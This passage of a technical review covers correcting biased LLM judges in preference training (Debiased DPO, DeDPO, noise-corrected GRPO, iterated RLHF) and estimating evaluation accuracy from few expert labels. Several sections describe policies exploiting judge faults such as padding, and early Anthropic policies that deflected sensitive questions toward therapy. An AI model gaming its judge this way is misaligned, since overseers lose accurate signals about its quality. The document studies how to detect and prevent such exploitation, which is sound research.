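In their main tests, Xia and colleagues took pairs with trusted labels, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of the pairs. They compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on this mix of labels and with DPO on the original labels. The original labels came from people for the forum-post summaries and dialogues, and from GPT-4o-mini for the film reviews. In a further test, they used a real weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and the much larger Qwen3-30B in place of people.

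| Task | Plain mixture | Debiased DPO | Trusted labels for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random errors | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates. A sentiment classifier compared the film reviews with those from the model before DPO, and language models compared the other outputs with reference responses. The trained models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters in the first three rows.

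Random errors make this an easy test. About a third of the labels in the plain mixture are wrong, but the errors aren't biased towards any kind of response, so they weaken the human preferences without reversing them. A judge that prefers padding can reverse them, as in the example above. In the two dialogue tests, the judge's labels were wrong about equally often (40% and 38%). Debiased DPO closed 92% of the gap between the plain mixture and full labelling when the errors were random, but only 60% with the weak judge. The two tests used different pairs and different evaluators, so the type of error may not fully explain the difference.

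Xia and colleagues also didn't train a model on the trusted 20% alone. Their results therefore show that the correction is better than carelessly mixing the judge's labels with the human ones, but not that using both is better than using the human labels alone.

The results for DIPO are weaker. It beat its plain-mixture baseline in all seven comparisons. On film reviews, for example, the win rate rose from 79.9% to 87.4%, compared with 96.4% for trusted labels throughout. But a simpler method, which trains on fixed pairs without any correction, beat DIPO in four of the seven. Adding a second estimate of the win rate, based only on human labels, improved DIPO every time. As Xia and colleagues define it, this addition also roughly doubles the reward relative to the KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from optimising the reward more strongly.

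### Tests on image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied almost the same loss to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. From each of two datasets they took 5,000 pairs of images, kept the human labels for 1,250, and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B label the rest. Unlike Xia and colleagues, they also trained on the 1,250 human labels alone. The table gives PickScore, an automatic score trained on human choices between images:

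| Dataset and generator | 1,250 human labels only | Plain mixture | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO did about as well as full human labelling on FiFA. On HPDv2 all the differences were small, and the plain mixture did slightly better with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even 3,750 more human labels hardly helped on that dataset, so a correction could improve little.

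Some of DeDPO's gain may not come from the judge's labels. When Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen with CLIP, an older model that agreed with people on only about half the pairs, DeDPO still scored 21.90 on FiFA with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Labels no better than coin flips can't explain an improvement over 21.76. The correction gives the human labels extra weight, which may have strengthened the training. But with SDXL, DeDPO with CLIP's labels scored 22.57, the same as the human labels alone.

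Pham and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare SDXL images for 200 prompts. It preferred DeDPO's images to the plain mixture's in more than three-quarters of cases. But it preferred DeDPO's images to those from the model trained on all 5,000 human labels too, by about 57% to 30%. DeDPO's loss only estimates the loss that full human labelling would give, so this second result suggests that Gemini's preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the images.

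With about 1,200 human labels, DeDPO's score barely changed when the number of judge labels rose from 3,800 to 98,800, staying between 21.89 and 21.96. Once judge labels are plentiful, the uncertainty comes mainly from the human labels.

### Correcting the reward in GRPO

For GRPO, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, correct pass-or-fail rewards using the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the corrected reward is

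$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

On average, the corrected reward equals the true reward if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. But the correction is a linear function of the judge's score, so the normalization in standard GRPO cancels it. The researchers therefore replaced GRPO's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the judge's errors, or used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

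With one reward model as the judge, ρ⁺ was 0.02 and ρ⁻ was 0.392. In the version without the division, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on school maths problems from 52.5% to 59.2%. The correction in that version only multiplies every advantage by 1/0.588, or 1.7, which has much the same effect as making the KL penalty 1.7 times weaker. Estimating the two error rates required about 1,500 problems with known answers.

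A judge that overrates padding makes more errors on some wrong answers than on others, which two overall error rates can't describe. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that corrections of this kind had failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and that nobody had tested them on errors a policy can learn to exploit.

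### Where the correction fails

An unbiased correction is right on average over many random samples of labels, but developers train with only one sample. If the judge overrates a fault found in 1% of the base model's notes, 40 randomly chosen notes will probably include no example, in which case the loss doesn't correct the error. If one of the 40 does have the fault, the correction treats the fault as though it affected 2.5% of notes instead of 1%.

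The weights could remedy this. If the labelled notes come from a source that produces the fault half the time, about 20 of the 40 will have it. Each of those gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so together they count as 1% of notes, which is the fault's actual rate. Developers could in principle use this to combine envelope samples, or outputs of the judge-optimised model, with a corrected loss, though none of these studies tested it. In Xia and colleagues' tests of Debiased DPO, both sets of labels came from the same pool of pairs, so every weight was 1.

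For long texts, the weights can become extreme. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token. If one model gives each token of two 500-token notes a probability 1% higher than another model does, the weight for the pair is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. A few such pairs would dominate the correction.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, reduce the variance by applying only part of the correction. The best share to apply, in their analysis, is

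$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+V}$$

where B is the size of the judge's bias in the training gradient and V is the variance of the best unbiased estimate of that gradient. If B² and V are equal, half the bias stays in. The method did better than unbiased corrections in their tests with scarce human labels. But a rare fault contributes little to B early in training, so this rule could leave the fault almost uncorrected just before training magnifies it.

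Another problem is memorisation. Pham and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to giving each human-labelled pair a new target:

$$\hat z+\frac{n+m}{n}\,(z-\hat z)$$

where n is the number of human-labelled pairs and m the number with only a judge's label. With 100 human labels among 1,000 pairs, a pair that the judge labels 1 and the physician labels 0 gets a target of −9. An ordinary target of 0 stops affecting the policy once it strongly prefers the right response. A target of −9 never does, because the policy can always lower the loss by preferring that response even more strongly. A large network could therefore keep improving its loss on a few dozen disputed pairs without changing how it writes other notes. Stopping early limits this, and Pham and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps.

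The correction also fails if developers have already used the same labels to improve the judge. A judge fitted to 40 notes may agree with the physician on nearly all of them and still be wrong on other notes. The error measured on those 40 is then close to zero, so the correction is too. Developers who want to repair the judge and correct the loss need separate labels for each.

Finally, the human labels cover only outputs like those that people saw. If the source of those outputs never invented vital signs, reweighting the labels can't make up for the missing examples. Debiased DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so its correction reflects the judge's errors on those pairs, not on what the policy writes later. DIPO's judge scores new outputs at every step, but the human labels stay the same and only their weights change. If a fault grows from 1% of outputs to 97%, the labeled examples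 of it need a weight of 97. DIPO keeps weights within a fixed range to prevent instability, and with a limit of 10 it would remove only about a tenth of the judge's error on that fault.

### When to correct the objective

Correcting the loss makes most sense for DPO on a fixed set of pairs, when developers have at least several hundred expert labels on a random sample of those pairs. It is particularly useful when the judge's mistakes are common but hard to describe, because developers don't need to write a rule or choose a feature such as length. It also works with a judge available only through an API, since it doesn't change the judge. Developers should also train on the expert labels alone, as Pham and colleagues did, to check whether adding the judge's labels helps.

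With a few dozen labels, correcting the judge is better than correcting the training objective. A physician's comment on one note can lead to a rule that covers every note, whereas in a corrected loss that note is one noisy data point. A corrected judge can also score new outputs throughout GRPO training, and developers can reuse it in later runs.

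## Repeating the correction while training runs

Developers usually collect expert labels before training starts, but the policy may later write outputs unlike any that the experts saw. One remedy is to repeat the correction during training. Developers pause training, have the experts label some of the policy's latest outputs, update the judge and continue. This can recover much more of the possible improvement than a single correction, but the most detailed experiments used thousands of labels.

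### Why a correction wears out

Suppose a physician labels 40 notes from the base model, most of them between 200 and 400 words long. In that range, longer notes are better because they cover more of the consultation, but beyond 500 words the extra text is padding. A correction fitted to these labels with a single term for length will reward length, which is right for nearly all the labelled notes. Training then pushes the policy towards 600-word notes, where the same term rewards padding. More labels on base-model samples would hardly help, because few of those notes are long, but a few labels on the policy's current notes would expose the problem.

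Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how accurately fine-tuned judges assess answers from newer models. They made nine judges by fine-tuning each of three models in three ways. Each judge had to pick the correct one of two answers to a competition-style maths problem, and the labels came from an answer key. They trained the judges on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%.

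That drop may be partly because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers, so out-of-date training data also contributed. For two of the three models tested, training an old judge further on newer answers worked almost as well as training a new one.

Judges were often less accurate, by up to 10 points, on questions missing from their training data than on new answers to questions they had seen. Where possible, developers should therefore collect labels on the prompts that the policy will train on.

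No model in that study was training against the judges. A policy in training moves towards whatever its judge overrates, so a correction could become inaccurate sooner. This doesn't always happen. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge stayed fairly well calibrated on the policy's changing answers for 100 steps, whereas in Kleinkop and colleagues' tests, a rewritten rubric nearly doubled the judge's error when the outputs shifted.

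### Iterated RLHF

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers. To address this, they used iterated RLHF. About once a week, they added new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new policy. Because training makes a policy's answers less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

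A controlled experiment tested whether the new comparisons were better or just more numerous. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from earlier models. The other learned from the same number, but a third of them compared answers from the latest policies, and another third compared answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the source of the answers made a difference as well as the number of comparisons.

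Judging also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between earlier models' answers, but on only 67% of comparisons between the latest policies' answers.

Fresh labels help only if they cover the kind of output that training should produce. Some of Anthropic's early policies answered every slightly sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. When collecting data on harmlessness, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to choose the *more harmful* of two answers. The reward model could learn from those labels what to avoid, but little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like.

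*RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports that iterated training also significantly improved Meta's Llama 2. A robotics experiment more directly compared updating the reward model with leaving it unchanged. According to the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), researchers refitted a reward model on a robot arm's own attempts between rounds of training. Two rounds raised the arm's success rate from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another. These results were 8 to 12 percentage points better than with an unchanged reward model.

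### Checking and relabelling during one run

The same idea can work within a single training run:

1. Have the experts label outputs from the current policy, and use the labels to update the judge.
2. Train against the updated judge for a fixed number of steps, such as 50.
3. Have the experts score a small sample of new outputs.
4. If the average expert score has not clearly fallen since the last check, return to step 2. If it has, stop training and return to step 1.

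Developers can also use labels from the checks for the next update. They should save the policy at each check so that they can go back to the last good version, because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse.

A check that uses more notes can detect a smaller fall in scores. Suppose a physician's scores vary from note to note with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two averages of 100 notes then has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall of 5 points would stand out. With 10 notes per check, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and a fall of 5 could easily be chance. Some cases are harder than others, so using the same consultations at every check reduces this noise.

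The judge's own score is a poor guide to when to stop. It usually keeps rising during overoptimisation, and scores from before and after an update to the judge aren't comparable. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes a run in which the judge's average score fell from 100.0 to 32.8 over 130 steps, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. It attributes the fall to changes in the rubric. To compare two rubrics, developers should apply both to the same saved outputs.

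In 2022, Anthropic researchers used a warning sign that needs no extra labels. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, which suggested that the policy was exploiting the first model. But both models learned from the same kind of data and could share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that training is safe.

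Another approach is to compare the judge with individual experts. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a judge at Netflix that decides which short explanations of recommendations may appear in the app. Every week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The rule raises an alert if

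$$M_{\text{judge}} < \operatorname{mean}(M_{\text{raters}}) - 2\,\operatorname{SD}(M_{\text{raters}})$$

where M is a measure of agreement with the majority verdict. If three raters agree with it 86%, 90% and 94% of the time, their mean is 90% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the alert sounds when the judge falls below 82%. The threshold usually drops in a week with difficult cases, when the raters disagree more. With three raters, however, the standard deviation is itself very uncertain.

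The judge triggered no alert in five weeks, but it was not used as a training reward, so no policy was learning to exploit it. The raters also noticed problems that the agreement measures missed, such as explanations that met every required criterion but were still confusing.

Developers can also update the judge on a fixed schedule. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this at every training iteration, using a human-labelled subset of the data.

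### How much of the gain repeated updates recover

Ye and Benton tested repeated updates on the two writing tasks described earlier. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety project. In each task, a second copy of the model that did the writing served as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on the stories, and Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it from 0 to 100.

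The researchers measured success as the share of the possible gain:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before training}}{\text{score after training on expert labels}-\text{score before training}}$$

The denominator depends partly on the researchers' decision to end the expert-label runs by hand when the outputs started becoming too similar.

| Correction to the judge | Gain recovered, stories | Expert labels needed, stories | Gain recovered, plans | Expert labels needed, plans |
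|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | | 39% | |
| Updated prompts | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The savings are relative to training on expert labels throughout. Fine-tuning also recovered the full gain on the stories, but it reduced the number of labels only by a factor of three.

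Even the small numbers of labels are large for human experts. Updating the prompts for the stories took about 3,000 labels, which would take a physician 500 hours at ten minutes each. A twentyfold reduction implies about 7,500 labels, or 1,250 hours at the same rate.

#### Updating the judge's prompt

Opus wrote each new rubric after reading ten labelled outputs, along with its own critiques and the judge's. For the stories, the researchers generated 20 candidate rubrics and measured how well each agreed with the expert on 800 labelled stories. They used the best three together as the judge. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored another 100 stories to check for overoptimisation. Most of the labels were therefore used to choose between rubrics and decide when to stop training, and very few were used to write the rubrics.

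For the stories, almost all of the benefit came from the first update. After 350 steps of training, new rubrics generally agreed with the expert less than the original rubrics had at the start. Even with a new rubric, the judge gave nearly every story a very high score, which left little signal for GRPO. Ye and Benton suggest that a judge becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against it. That seems plausible, because hundreds of steps have pushed the policy toward stories that this particular model overrates, and new instructions may not change the model's underlying preferences enough.

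For the plans, updated rubrics recovered slightly less of the gain than the uncorrected judge. Haiku was already a fairly good judge with the original prompt, so there was less for the rubrics to improve.

Adding worked examples to the prompt did no better. When all tasks shared one set of examples, overoptimisation began sooner than with rubrics. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gain but required around 5,000 labels. The same approach did not improve results on the plans.

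Rubric updates have worked better in VeriFine, a system for training models to reason about driving (*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*). When the policy stops improving, an AI agent edits the judge's rubric and asks human experts to settle disagreements. This raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85. With the same training budget, the policy's score rose from 68 to 83.

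#### Fine-tuning the judge on critiques

Fine-tuning was more effective. The researchers trained the judge to reproduce the expert's whole critique as well as its score, and gave it new examples at fixed intervals. For the stories, the smallest version started with 3,000 labels and added 1,500 every 500 steps. For the plans, starting with 3,000 labels and adding 1,500 every 250 steps was enough to recover the full gain.

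This method isn't suitable for a developer with a few dozen labels. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned Qwen on a small number of critiques, it agreed with the expert less than before. Agreement improved only with more labels and repeated passes over them, so Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch.

A judge trained only on the expert's scores failed much sooner, even though it had as many labels as the largest critique-trained version (20,000 at the start and 10,000 more at each update). Overoptimisation began within 200 steps of every update. Each update sharply improved the judge's agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the improvement disappeared within a few hundred steps.

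One likely reason is that a score of 62 doesn't show whether the expert disliked the clichés or the ending. Many rules could fit the same scores, including shortcuts that stop working when the stories change, and the critique narrows the possibilities. But the critique-trained judge also wrote an assessment before scoring, while the other gave a number directly. Some of the benefit may have come from this reasoning step, as in the earlier study at Meta and Yale.

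The written comments seem to contain most of what the judge needs. In another version, the researchers showed the judge the expert's comments without a score and had it write its own assessments. They then trained it to produce those assessments without seeing the comments. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as training on full critiques with the same number of labels. A physician who comments on notes but finds it hard to score them could therefore still help train a judge.

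#### Choosing which outputs to use

Ye and Benton also tried three ways of choosing the outputs to include in the judge's prompt:

- at random;
- those whose scores varied most when the judge graded them ten times;
- those where the judge's GRPO advantage differed most from the expert's.

The last rule requires expert labels for every candidate, so it can help choose which critiques to show the judge but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Neither rule improved agreement with the expert, either at the start or after training. Two prompts written from the same outputs differed more from each other than the averages for the three selection methods did.

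This result is compatible with the clinical experiment, where notes from the judge-optimised model were more useful than base-model notes. Ye and Benton chose from about 100 outputs of a single policy, so all three methods drew on outputs with the same kinds of fault. For these comparisons, they also measured only agreement with the expert, not the effect on a trained policy.

Their results come from two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. Claude supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiments could not reveal faults that Claude overlooks.

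### Predicting improvement from agreement

Training runs are expensive, so developers want to know in advance whether a judge will improve the policy. Ye and Benton derived a statistic for this by working out how one small training step changes the expert's average score.

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the current policy writes output y, R(y) the expert's score and A(y) the judge's advantage. If training changes each probability in proportion to the advantage, then

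$$\Delta\pi(y)\approx\eta\,\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where η is a small step size. The expert's average score is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all outputs, so it changes by

$$\Delta J\approx\sum_y \Delta\pi(y)\,R(y)\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,A(y)\big]$$

The expert's score should rise if the product of that score and the judge's advantage, averaged over prompts, is positive.

Suppose the expert scores four stories 80, 60, 40 and 20, while the judge scores them 60, 80, 40 and 20. The judge's advantages are +0.45, +1.34, −0.45 and −1.34, and the average product of advantage and expert score is about 18. Because this is positive, training should improve the stories even though the judge ranks the best two in the wrong order.

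The advantages for each prompt average zero, so the average product is also the covariance between the expert's scores and the judge's advantages. Ye and Benton usually report the correlation instead, which is 0.8 here. They calculate it separately for each prompt and average the results, so a judge can't get a high correlation just by telling easy prompts from hard ones.

The correlation was useful for comparing similar judges. Rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies, and the correlation fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit. But in some later rounds, the expert's score fell even though the correlation was positive.

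One reason is that the statistic describes only the next small step. Suppose half of a model's notes are plain, 49% are better and 1% contain a serious fault. The expert gives these notes 0, 1 and −1 points, while the judge gives them 0, 1 and 2. Under ideal training, the correlation soon changes sign:

| Optimisation pressure | Better notes | Faulty notes | Average true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
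| β = 0 (base model) | 49% | 1% | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| β = 2 | 78% | 12% | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| β = 4 | 47% | 52% | −0.05 | −0.96 |

At the start, the faulty notes are too rare to affect the correlation much. By β = 2, the average true reward is higher than at the start but already falling. A developer who measured the correlation only on base-model samples would have seen no sign of the decline.

The derivation also treats every output as independent, but a change to a network's weights affects many outputs at once. Ye and Benton found that their estimates were usually too optimistic and often predicted an increase when the expert's score was falling. They suggest that quality can collapse much more suddenly than it improves, for example when outputs become incoherent or far too long.

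Using a correlation instead of a covariance can also hide harm, because it gives prompts where the expert sees almost no difference between outputs the same weight as prompts where the differences are large. Measuring the correlation accurately took on the order of 1,000 labels, so it is a poor test for developers who have only a few dozen.

### Reweighting old labels

Developers can sometimes update a judge without collecting new labels. In the example of the overlong notes, suppose a few of the physician's original labels were for notes of about 600 words. If the current policy writes such notes 20 times as often as the base model did, the developers can give each of those labels 20 times the weight when they refit the correction. The correction's length term may then turn negative.

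Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to a reward model that learns from pairs of outputs. They weight each labelled pair by a ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the base model's, as in Debiased DPO, and recalculate the weights as the policy changes. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new pairs from the current policy.

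They also give a limit on how far the refitted reward model can fall short of the best one available. With probability at least 1 − δ, its extra loss on the current policy's outputs is at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here N is the number of labelled pairs, W is the largest possible weight, and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. ℜ_N measures how easily the reward model can fit noise, and it shrinks as N grows. The extra loss therefore approaches zero as labels are added, whereas a reward model fitted without weights may stay worse no matter how many labels are used. But if W doubles, keeping the second term the same requires four times as many labels.

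In the experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels for about 278,000 pairs. The researchers trained a policy, recalculated the weights, refitted the reward model and continued training, for three rounds. They also changed the KL penalty so that each round measured distance from the latest policy instead of the base model. The table shows how often the labelling model preferred the policy's output to a reference answer:

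| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several training runs. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

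Much of the improvement may come from changing the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from the base model. In one comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. However, weakening the original penalty did not match the full method.

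Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001 to avoid extreme values, which made the weights almost equal. The weight of 21,000 in the earlier example of two long notes would become 1.01. Larger powers, up to 0.03, did no better, though all of them beat ordinary training. The experiments therefore only weakly support the idea that reweighting can replace new labels.

The method also requires the original model's probability for every labelled output. Like Debiased DPO, it can't correct a fault that is missing from the old labels. The gains levelled off with more rounds, and the win rate was 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five.

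### Continuing or starting again

After updating the judge, developers can continue training the current policy or restart from the base model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares these choices over four rounds, using a small policy of 410 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers.

Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer weights improved the average run, but the worst runs still did not recover.

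Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far also worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Ye and Benton found that restarting worked for language-model judges too. They trained the original Qwen model against the judge from each successive round of fine-tuning on the stories. Training against the first judge, which had learned only from base-model samples, did not recover the full gain. Training against the second or third judge did, without any further updates. The later judges had also seen more labels, which may explain part of the difference.

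All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the base model's. The later judges did better only on outputs from several hundred steps into training, so a test on base-model samples would not have shown which judge was safe to train against.

For developers with few labels, this supports the earlier strategy of labelling outputs from the model trained against the original judge, then training the base model against the corrected judge. They should keep some labels to check the second run, because the new policy may exploit a fault in the judge that the first policy didn't.

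## How many expert labels are needed

The number of expert labels needed depends on their use. A few dozen are enough to get a rough estimate of a judge's average error or to correct its scores with a straight-line fit. A more flexible correction can need a thousand or more. Finding a rare error that training would exploit can take five labels or several hundred, depending on which outputs the experts label.

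### Estimating an average

Suppose a physician scores n randomly chosen notes, and the judge scores those notes and many others. The developers want the average score that the physician would give to all of them. The refined version of the residual estimator in the section on the training objective is

$$\bar z_n+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat z}_{\text{all}}-\bar{\hat z}_n\right)$$

Here z̄_n is the physician's average on the labelled notes. The bracket is the judge's average on all the notes minus its average on the labelled ones, and λ is the weight given to the judge. With unlimited judge scores, the judge's overall average is known exactly, so the variance of the estimate is Var(z − λẑ)/n. The best weight is λ = Cov(z, ẑ)/Var(ẑ), which reduces the variance to

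$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the physician's scores and the judge's. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(z)/n. The n labels are therefore as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would be without the judge, and this number is called the effective labels.

| Correlation between judge and expert | Effective labels from 40 expert labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 |
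| 0.5 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 211 |

The gain is small unless the correlation is high. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, the overall correlation of 0.47 would make 40 labels worth 51. Among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27, they would be worth 43.

If the judge has scored only N notes in total, the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

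*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses this relationship to plan studies. If ρ² is 0.7, a study with 2,000 judge scores needs 65 human reviews to match the precision of 200 human reviews alone. Adding more judge scores would save at most five more human reviews, because the minimum is 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60.

Developers can save a few more reviews by labelling more of the kinds of output that the judge predicts poorly. In Kim's calculations, this saved up to 13% of the reviews when ρ² was 0.8 for one kind of output and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

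#### Simulations with small samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the formula in simulations for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations measured how many human labels alone would detect a difference between two systems as reliably as a smaller number combined with 1,000 judge scores. At ρ² = 0.4, each label combined with judge scores was worth 1.57 labels alone on average and 1.36 in the worst case. The formula gives 1.56 for 100 labels among 1,000 scores, close to the simulated average, and 1.67 for unlimited judge scores. At ρ² = 0.2, the worst case was 1.06, and Arawjo recommends against using a judge when ρ² is below 0.2.

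The package reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system. Even 30 labels give only a rough idea of how much the judge helps. If the measured ρ² is 0.4, the 95% interval for the true gain runs from about 1.1 to 2.9. Perfect agreement on 30 labels is also misleading. The formula then assumes the judge is flawless, but the judge could still be wrong on up to about 10% of outputs. For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements, one in each direction.

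A small sample of labels can reveal a large average error in a judge's scores. In one demonstration with synthetic data, a judge scored feedback written in an ordinary style and a plainer one. The plainer feedback was 1.5 points better out of 25, but it was also shorter, and the judge favoured length, so it scored the plainer feedback 0.08 points lower. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each style gave the plainer feedback an estimated advantage of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The same problem could arise when developers compare a model before and after training, if training changes the length of its outputs.

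### The limit of two

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that using a judge often can't reduce the number of expert labels needed to evaluate a model by more than half. The main result applies to pass-or-fail verdicts when the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good answer. It also assumes that the experts label a random sample and that the estimate of the model's score is unbiased.

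Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge is right about 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten bad answers but also rejects ten good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels. If 99% of the answers were good and the judge were right 99% of the time, each label would be worth 1.98.

The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method can do better than the weighted estimator above. The second writes ρ² in terms of the model's success rate, the judge's agreement with the expert, and the share of bad answers that the judge rejects. It then searches for the largest possible value. The search leads to the situation in the example, where the judge rejects every bad answer and its agreement rate a equals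 the model's success rate:

$$\rho^2=\frac{2a-1}{2a}$$

This approaches one half as a approaches 1 but never reaches it, so each label is always worth less than two.

Real judges often do much worse than this limit. A judge as lenient as those that checked feedback on students' programs is right about 91% of the time, but its ρ² is only 0.06. With such a judge, 100 expert labels would be as useful as 106 without it.

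The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the judge is much stronger than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2-7B on multiple-choice questions. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

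### Correcting a pass rate

Another way to correct a pass rate uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good outputs that it passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes a share p of all outputs:

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of a very large set of notes, and a physician's labels show that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%.

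Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to calculate the uncertainty. If the physician labelled m₁ good notes and m₀ bad ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}$$

With half the labelled notes good and half bad, the 95% error bars are as follows, in percentage points:

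| Method | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's labels alone | ±14 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±18 | ±9 |
| Weighted residual estimator | ±11 | ±5.5 |

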